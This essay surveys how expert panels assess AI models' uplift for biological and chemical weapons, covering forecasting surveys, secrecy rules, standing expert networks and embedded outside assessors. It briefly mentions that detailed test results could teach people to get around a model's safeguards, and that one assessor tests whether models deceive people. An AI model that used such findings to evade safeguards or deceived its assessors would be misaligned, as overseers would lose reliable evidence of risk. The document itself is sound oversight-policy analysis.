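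Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change after such a surprising result, but a reasonable one because many other things affect whether an outbreak happens. The answers also moved closer together, though this may be partly because respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then and followed the group.

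In the earlier survey, the median expert said the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of event. The surveys used different panels, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But people may predict a large increase in risk when they imagine a breakthrough, then decide it mattered less than they thought when it comes early and nothing terrible follows. Organisers who use conditional estimates to turn test scores into risks should ask the same experts again once a model gets the score.

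### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions about disasters and tried to change one another's minds. People often cite this older comparison when arguing about whom to trust, but there are no results to check the predictions against. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 15 in long-term risks in general, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and nine in climate.

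Many of the experts belonged to the same community. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The organisers had looked for experts partly through organisations that work on such risks, and these organisations tend to attract people who think the risks are high.

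Williams counts 14 biological risk experts instead of 12 in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Eight were graduate students, and the most common speciality was health security. Only one listed synthetic biology and one bioengineering, so hardly any would have counted as "bench science" experts on a panel on AI misuse.

The two groups nearly agreed about natural diseases. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of a natural pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity, and the median expert gave 0.85%. For an engineered pathogen, the superforecaster figure was 0.8% and the expert figure was 3%. The relative gap was widest for human extinction by 2100 from an engineered pathogen, which superforecasters put at 0.01% and experts at 1%.

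Only seven of the 14 experts completed the final survey, so the 1% is the median of seven answers. During the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of this risk fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. That rise may be due as much to some experts dropping out as to others changing their minds.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill 100,000 people by 2050, which was lower than the superforecasters' forecast, yet they put the risk of extinction a hundred times higher than the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a disaster could happen, or may have been thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The hundredfold gap doesn't show which group was right. Two of the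 narrower questions, on malaria deaths and mRNA vaccines, were due to resolve in 2024, but their results would provide very little evidence about engineered pandemics.

### Should forecasters replace domain experts?

The trial gives some support for asking superforecasters how often people will succeed at something. A virologist is more likely to start from the details of the work than from how similar efforts have gone, which can make success easier to picture. But forecasters have biases too. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that, on average, they overestimate how large the effects in social science experiments will be.

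Predicting a success rate is different from judging whether a particular plan is sound. Suppose a panel has to grade 100 plans, of which ten would work. A superforecaster who knows nothing about chemistry could give every plan a 10% chance and be perfectly calibrated, but wouldn't know which ten would work. A chemist who gave those ten a 60% chance and the others 30% would be badly calibrated, but far more useful to a company deciding which of its model's answers to block.

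Superforecasters predicted the trial's low success rate better than virologists did, but specialists were needed to find the mistakes with the DNA that help explain that rate. Neither forecasting study tested whether superforecasters can spot an error in a laboratory plan.

It makes more sense for domain experts and forecasters to divide the work. The experts can list the ways a novice might fail and judge whether a model's advice would prevent each failure, and the forecasters can help turn those judgments into a probability. Both should start from the trial's figure of 6.6% for novices without AI. METR notes that novices' ability without AI used to be a major point of disagreement, and a virologist who has seen that figure has much less reason to answer 30%.

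### Trials with newer models

Newer models have replaced those in the trial, and four came out while it was running. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million and says a team of four needed more than a year, but it considers finding skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still reliable.

There is far less laboratory evidence than one would expect from the number of published studies. Gupta and colleagues' July 2026 comparison of uplift studies includes three laboratory trials, with 8, 10 and 153 participants. In September, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cited the 153-person trial for its account of laboratory uplift.

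The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection (November 2026), describes a newer study in which ten novices wrote plans with Reflection's Beam model and ten with another model, Kimi K3. The study didn't involve laboratory work. The company concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the comparison can't establish that, because no group worked without AI and the company acknowledges that the results aren't statistically significant. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

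After seeing the 2025 results of the Active Site trial, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted what a repeat would find. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the old mistakes, which is a reason to think 7% may be too low. If it is, these respondents will have underestimated how quickly the models improve, as the earlier panel did with the virology test.

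## Secrecy, independence and standing expert networks

Keeping up with new models takes experts who can start work at short notice, and some of the best-qualified people are hard to use even with plenty of notice. Some know classified information. Others could explain exactly why a model's advice would fail, but the explanation would help an attacker. Organisers can work around both problems, though this usually means that outsiders can check less.

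### Why some specialists can't speak freely

Much of what governments know about biological weapons comes from old weapons programmes, defensive research and intelligence. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that assessing biological risks probably takes experience of countering weapons proliferation. They add that people with that experience may work in only a few government bodies, which makes them difficult to hire.

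Secrecy rules may prevent a government scientist who joins a panel from assessing a model's answers. If a former weapons scientist marks an answer as correct, that can confirm classified information. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act covers information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it, so a company that collected experts' answers on the subject could accidentally create classified documents.

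Treaties limit what anyone can test. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the chemicals most closely tied to weapons only in small quantities, for purposes such as medical and protective research. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological agents without a peaceful justification. Assessors therefore cannot lawfully carry out a real attack plan to see whether it works. Export laws are a smaller difficulty for international panels, because sharing some technical knowledge with a foreign colleague can count as an export.

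Findings can also be dangerous to share even when no law forbids it. EBRC warned the US government that someone could use a test for hazards to find hazards, and that detailed results could show people how to get around a model's safeguards. Even a precise definition of a dangerous capability can reveal sensitive information. A reviewer's most useful comment on a plan, that a particular step would fail and why, would also help an attacker most.

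### Panels with access to secrets

The most direct solution is a panel of outside scientists who can work with classified material. US intelligence officials set one up, the Biological Sciences Experts Group, in November 2006, after a commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, among others, called for better access to biologists. Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* describes how the group draws consultants from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations. They can help design experiments, advise on interpreting results and review the agencies' technical programmes.

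*Experts Advise IC on Classified Biosecurity Activities* (Aftergood, 2010) says the original plan was for the group to have 12 members from outside government, backed by a larger network. The group could advise on intelligence work but could not gather intelligence or write its own intelligence reports. Its members' names are secret unless they choose to reveal them.

Outsiders know almost nothing about how well this worked. In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence refused to disclose anything about what the group had done in response to a freedom-of-information request (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2010). The group may have been excellent, but nobody outside government can check whether it had the right specialists or whether their advice was correct.

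The agencies hired the group's members through a programme originally meant to bring in social scientists, but Vogel, who studies how technical knowledge spreads, saw no sign that the group included any. She thinks this likely gap matters because social scientists have studied how slowly biotechnology becomes usable. In the case studies she cites, successful innovations typically took about 35 years to mature. She openly favours this slower picture over the view that biotechnology is quickly becoming easy for everyone, and the case studies cover commercial products from before today's AI. Still, a panel of only biologists could easily miss how training, teamwork and management affect whether a method works somewhere new.

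In August 2025 the US government announced cuts to the centre that had managed the group, for a saving of about $29 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan doesn't mention the experts group. People who might have relied on a secret network may never learn that it has shrunk or closed.

Secrecy can also separate experts from each other. In late 2011, two research teams wanted to publish work on how a bird flu virus could become airborne. A government advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, first recommended leaving out the methods and later changed its mind. Vogel reviewed the episode in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* and wrote that the intelligence analysts responsible for judging such threats had no access to the papers or the board's discussions, and became involved only after its first recommendation.

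The board also spoke with the two lead scientists but didn't visit their laboratories or interview their teams in depth, so it couldn't judge how much tacit knowledge the work had required. Yet Vogel and Knight (2014) point out in *Analytic outreach for intelligence* that US analysts have a duty to know the leading experts in their subjects and to look for chances to consult them openly. The organiser of a secret panel should therefore decide at the start which other experts will see its material, and when.

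### Stand-in tasks and tiered disclosure

Harmless stand-in tasks, such as the work with the bacterium in the Los Alamos study, avoid most of these problems. Anyone qualified can run them, and researchers can publish everything. But the people best able to judge how closely a stand-in resembles the work of concern may not be free to discuss that work. An organiser could ask a government specialist only whether the real work would be easier than the stand-in, harder or about the same. That answer is much easier to clear for publication than an explanation, though readers would have to take it on trust.

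Tiered disclosure means giving different readers different amounts of detail. More than 50 experts from universities, companies and government discussed AI and biology at a meeting in Washington in June 2025. According to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), several of them wanted public findings for the sake of accountability and protected channels for sensitive details. An assessment of a new model could divide its material like this:

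| Reader | What they could see | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Number of experts, their fields, the method, the spread of grades and the conclusion | That the grades were right |
| Vetted outside assessors | The questions, the model's answers and the graders' reasons, without the most hazardous details | That the missing details don't change the result |
| A few people at the developer and in government | Everything | Nothing, but they have interests of their own |

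The middle row is the most valuable. If a second group of specialists can regrade a sample of answers and publish how often they agreed with the first, the public gets some evidence about quality without seeing anything dangerous.

EBRC recommends withholding detailed results until developers have had time to fix a weakness, including developers of other models that probably share it. This is sensible, but it lets a slow company delay bad news. Researchers who find faults in software often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish anyway. A weakness that helps people misuse biology may be too dangerous to publish on a deadline, but the assessors could still disclose that a serious problem remains. The company also shouldn't decide alone what is too hazardous to publish, because outsiders can find it hard to tell embarrassing results from dangerous ones.

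### How standing networks differ

A standing network of experts means an organiser doesn't have to start each search from scratch. But the existing networks were set up for different purposes, and only some could supply graders for a new model.

| Network | Who picks members | How long they serve | Who pays or hosts | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Advisory Board of the chemical weapons treaty body | Director-General, from states' nominees | Three years, at most twice in a row | The treaty body covers travel and daily expenses for one meeting a year | Members and reports |
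| That board's working group on AI | Director-General | One year | The EU and the US, with China hosting a meeting | Members, speakers and the full report |
| Biological Sciences Experts Group | US intelligence officials | Not public | US government | Almost nothing |
| NTI working groups | NTI | Meetings planned through 2025 | NTI | Summaries |
| EBRC Security Working Group | Drawn from EBRC's members | No fixed term | A public-private partnership | Position papers |
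| EU scientific panel on AI | European Commission | Two years, renewable | The Commission, with possible fees from member states | Some of its advice |
| British and US government AI institutes | Government, as employer | As long as they are employed | Taxpayers | Whatever the institute publishes |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, has the clearest rules. OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004) sets out a board of 25 people who serve as independent experts, not as representatives of their governments. If everyone served two full terms (six years), the board would replace about four members a year. That matches OPCW's *Call for Nominations to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), which announced four departures and invited each state to propose up to two people.

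This system keeps bringing in new members and makes it hard for one funder or circle of friends to dominate. It also allows government scientists to take part openly. OPCW's members in 2025 included a research director at Sweden's defence research agency who specialises in analysing chemical warfare agents. But scientists have little chance of joining unless their government nominates them, and the rules specify "eminent persons", although Burgman and colleagues found that eminence was a poor guide to accuracy. The lack of a fee also favours people whose employers will release them without compensation.

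The board's working group on AI shows what such a network can produce. Its 15 members came from 14 states. Nine worked at universities or a military academy, and the others included an Austrian officer from a CBRN defence centre and people from Google DeepMind, Accenture and Chemical.AI, which sells software for planning chemical syntheses. In 2025 they met three times in person and every two weeks online, and heard 26 presentations, 13 of them from invited outsiders. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the group's full findings, its instructions and the employers of everyone involved.

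The group considered what AI is changing in chemistry and what the OPCW should do about it. It didn't test whether a particular model gives uplift, so its report can't replace a grading panel. The report recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies selling synthesis-planning software and warn them about misuse. One such company had an employee in the group and another employee among the speakers. Members have to disclose anything that might affect their impartiality, but to the Director-General, not the public. Excluding these people would have been a mistake, because they know the software better than almost anyone, but it would have been better to publish their disclosures.

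The group also used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine members' contributions into draft text, and described this in an annex. Members reviewed the text, and the report isn't about Anthropic, but a panel grading an Anthropic model would need a stricter rule.

The *International AI Safety Report* involves governments differently. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues had full control over the content. This lets governments raise objections without choosing the authors. A dual-use panel could copy this arrangement by having states nominate reviewers while an organiser picks the graders by role profile.

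Biology has had no equivalent of the chemical board. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) held a two-day trial meeting of a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. It brought 38 technical experts from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to discuss AI. The participants wanted continuous review of the subject.

Non-profit organisations have partly filled the gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran two online working groups in the autumn of 2024, one on safeguards for biological design tools and one on evaluating risks. More than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations took part across the two, according to Teran in *NTI*. One participant valued the group's knowledge of related subjects, such as laboratory automation and DNA order screening. A few months later NTI and RAND gathered about 25 experts in Paris, and RAND's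 *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* lists the eight actions they proposed.

Meetings like these are quick to arrange and useful for agreeing on priorities, but they are a weaker source of independent judgement because the host chooses the guests and writes the summary. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the Washington meeting in June 2025, and one of the institute's staff wrote a briefing paper that participants received beforehand. FAS disclosed both facts, and many participants held other views. Summaries from different hosts also aren't independent of each other if the hosts invite the same few dozen people.

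The EU's scientific panel has more formal power. It can have up to 60 members, who advise the EU's AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from a model. The AI Act requires members to be independent of AI developers and to have scientific or technical expertise in AI. The expertise requirement could exclude an experienced virologist who knows little about AI. So while the panel can judge whether someone tested a model properly, the AI Office may need other people to judge the biology.

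Government institutes are the only networks discussed here with staff who test models all year round. Britain's began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and is now called the AI Security Institute. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. These institutes can get security clearances for their staff and ask colleagues at weapons laboratories for help, which no charity can do. But the public sees only what the institutes release. Governments also have an interest in the success of their countries' AI companies, which an outside assessor may not share.

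### What the rules require of assessors

Few rules specify what an assessor has to know, but the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does so in some detail. Companies can sign the code to show how they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the field where the harm would occur. Suitable evidence includes a relevant PhD, recognised publications, three years of applied work in the field, or having designed a widely used test for the risk. Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the field and experience of testing models.

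Three years of applied work is a useful alternative to a PhD because it allows technicians to qualify. The last route, designing a popular test, is more doubtful, since a computer scientist could design one for biology using questions other people wrote. The code also lets a company go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found no qualified ones. Regulators could keep companies from using this exception too easily by asking for evidence of the search, such as how many people the company approached for each role and how many names appeared on two independent lists.

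*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Independence and subject knowledge are separate qualifications. An accounting firm with no ties to a developer could check whether the company followed its own safety procedures, but it would need chemists to check whether those procedures were adequate.

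A looser commitment is the voluntary accord that the US president and the leaders of several large AI companies signed in October 2026, which calls for independent assessments, among other things. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) objects that the accord largely leaves companies to define the safeguards and to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He wants an agreed response to each warning sign, such as evidence that AI has helped someone without advanced training get past a problem that used to need expert judgement. Recognising that sign requires knowing which problems used to need expert judgement, so the rule would work only if domain experts were already in place.

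### Assessors inside the companies

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let outside assessors work within their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's four embedded assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Neither arrangement seems designed to supply chemists or biologists. Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive people, METR for measuring the length of tasks a model can complete alone, and Transluce and Goodfire for studying what happens inside models. METR has the clearest connection to laboratory biology, since it helped run the trial of 153 novices. That experience would help it judge the design of an uplift study, but it doesn't give its staff expertise in virology.

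METR's other recent work also addresses machine learning questions, which METR is well qualified to answer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers AI automating research and development. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

OpenAI and Anthropic get their biological expertise in other ways. SecureBio, for example, tests OpenAI's models before release, and Anthropic convenes its own panel. So the assessors with the deepest access mostly aren't the ones who know biology. OpenAI's embedded assessors cover safeguards and can measure how often a filter blocks questions about viruses, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether the answers that got through would help anyone. OpenAI says it uses outside testing partly to protect against blind spots, and assessors from one discipline will probably share some.

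A biologist embedded in an AI company could check what an outside tester rarely sees, such as how the company picked its graders, which experts disagreed and whether anyone left out an inconvenient grade. One person couldn't also cover chemistry and nuclear science, but could tell the company when it needed another expert.

Anderljung and colleagues judge independence by who chooses and pays the assessors, who sets the questions and methods, who controls access, and who decides what happens to the results. A developer that controls any of these can put pressure on the assessment. In METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, access was good, since OpenAI provided the final model, a version it called "railfree", and the model's unedited reasoning. But METR had little independence over publication, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post first, as METR disclosed at the top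 of the post.

The newer agreements give assessors more control over results. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. But both developers still chose their assessors and decide how long they stay. METR published both its original review of the Anthropic risk report and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ, so readers can see which opinions changed after Anthropic proposed revisions.

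### Proposals for larger networks

The simplest proposal is a roster of specialists, shared by governments, companies and testing organisations, that would record each person's role, clearance, conflicts of interest and availability. Without one, every organiser contacts the same well-known people just before a release. RAND's participants suggested something similar for institutions, with bodies such as the World Health Organization serving as points of contact.

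The roster would also attract spies and criminals, because it would show who knows about dangerous subjects. Keeping the names in separate national lists, and telling a coordinator only how many people each list has for each role, would reduce that risk. Another objection is that everyone would end up using the same experts. If one chemist grades models for four companies, that chemist's mistakes appear in four assessments that look independent.

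Secondments would address the shortage of government knowledge. Anderljung and colleagues want governments to provide expertise for assessments that bear on national security, and a weapons laboratory could do this by lending a scientist to a testing organisation for six months. The scientist would bring experience that the organisation could not recruit through advertising, and would return with a much better understanding of AI. But the laboratory might still forbid the scientist to explain their grades, and a company might hesitate to show its model to someone who will soon return to government work. Another problem with secondments to companies is that people may hope for permanent jobs there.

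The working group of the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, proposes exchanges that pair countries advanced in AI with countries still developing those skills. It also wants the OPCW to hire data scientists. Because the OPCW is short of AI specialists and AI companies are short of chemists, exchanging experts could help both, if neither side treats the visitors as its representatives.

Most laboratory scientists could learn enough about current models in a few days to grade answers sensibly, whereas a machine learning researcher would need years to learn bench work. Short courses would open panels to people who have never worked on AI, including technicians. The training goes out of date quickly, though, and if one organisation runs all the courses, participants may pick up its opinions along with the facts. To limit this, an organiser could ask a sceptic and someone worried about misuse to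 teach each course together.

Anderljung and colleagues also recommend standard contracts, legal protection for honest mistakes, pay high enough to attract top experts, and several competing teams that earn rewards for finding flaws. Legal protection matters most for individuals, since a university chemist has no lawyers to handle a dispute over a confidentiality agreement. Graders who earn more when a model looks dangerous have a reason to grade it that way, so it would be safer to reward a flaw only after another expert has confirmed it.

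Their proposal to accredit assessors has a similar drawback. Accreditation would help small companies find qualified people, but an agency could easily end up judging assessors by their degrees and job titles. Basing renewal partly on scored questions would reduce this problem.

Anderljung and colleagues also called for at least six months of outside scrutiny before the most capable models are released. When they wrote this in 2023, GPT-4 had recently had about that long. Companies would strongly resist such a delay now, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only months after METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. FAS suggests a permanent team that could measure uplift quickly and repeat its measurements as models change. One participant at its meeting had complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. A permanent team would be much faster, but it would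 need steady funding, and its funders could gain a lot of influence.

Rotation limits that influence and stops a network from becoming a closed group. The OPCW's limit of six consecutive years is a reasonable model for a field with thousands of qualified people, but it would work badly for former weapons inspectors, who are too few to replace. Limits could vary by role, and people who have to step down could train their successors and return after a break.

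Vogel suggests a forum in which intelligence analysts and many kinds of experts discuss a threat with a mediator, who identifies the strengths and weaknesses of each position. This should reduce the distrust she found in the bird flu case. But it would be slow, and some participants still couldn't share what they knew.

### Measuring a network

An organiser should start by counting the people available for each role, and pay most attention to the lowest number.

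But not everyone on a roster will be available when needed. Suppose a panel needs three production chemists, and each chemist on the roster has a 30% chance of being free in any given fortnight. With 12 names, the chance of getting at least three is about 75%. With 18, it is about 94%. These figures assume that each chemist's availability is independent of the others', which is too optimistic for academics, who tend to be busy at the same time during exam season.

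The share of panel members who depend on the largest funder can be a misleading measure of common ties, so an organiser also needs to count the pairs of members who share a funder. Suppose that in one panel of 12, seven people share a funder and the other five each have a different one, while in another panel of 12, three funders support four people each. The largest funder's share is 58% in the first panel and 33% in the second, which makes the second look much more independent. But of the 66 possible pairs in each panel, 21 share a funder in the first and 18 in the second. The same count works for employers, former supervisors and co-authors. Many biologists have legitimately worked together, so a high count is a reason to recruit more widely and not evidence of bias.

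Accuracy is the most important measure and the hardest to get. A network can give its members a few scored questions every month, chosen to match their roles, and keep the results for years. Small differences between people won't mean much, because someone whose true accuracy on yes-or-no questions is 70% will typically score between 60% and 80% on a set of 20. Comparing whole groups, such as members and qualified non-members, is more informative. If the non-members do just as well, the network's selection process isn't finding better judges, although it may still be saving time.

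The OPCW's Director-General announced the working group on AI in July 2024, the group started work in January 2025 and its report came out in March 2026. Twenty months from announcement to report is acceptable for a broad review of a technology, but several generations of models can appear in that time. For testing a new model, it is more useful to know how many days after a request every role has a qualified person with a signed contract, a conflict check and access to the system. An organiser can measure this with an unannounced drill once or twice a year, using a harmless question and normal pay. The organiser should record which role took longest to fill, since recruiting more people for the other roles won't make the panel ready sooner.
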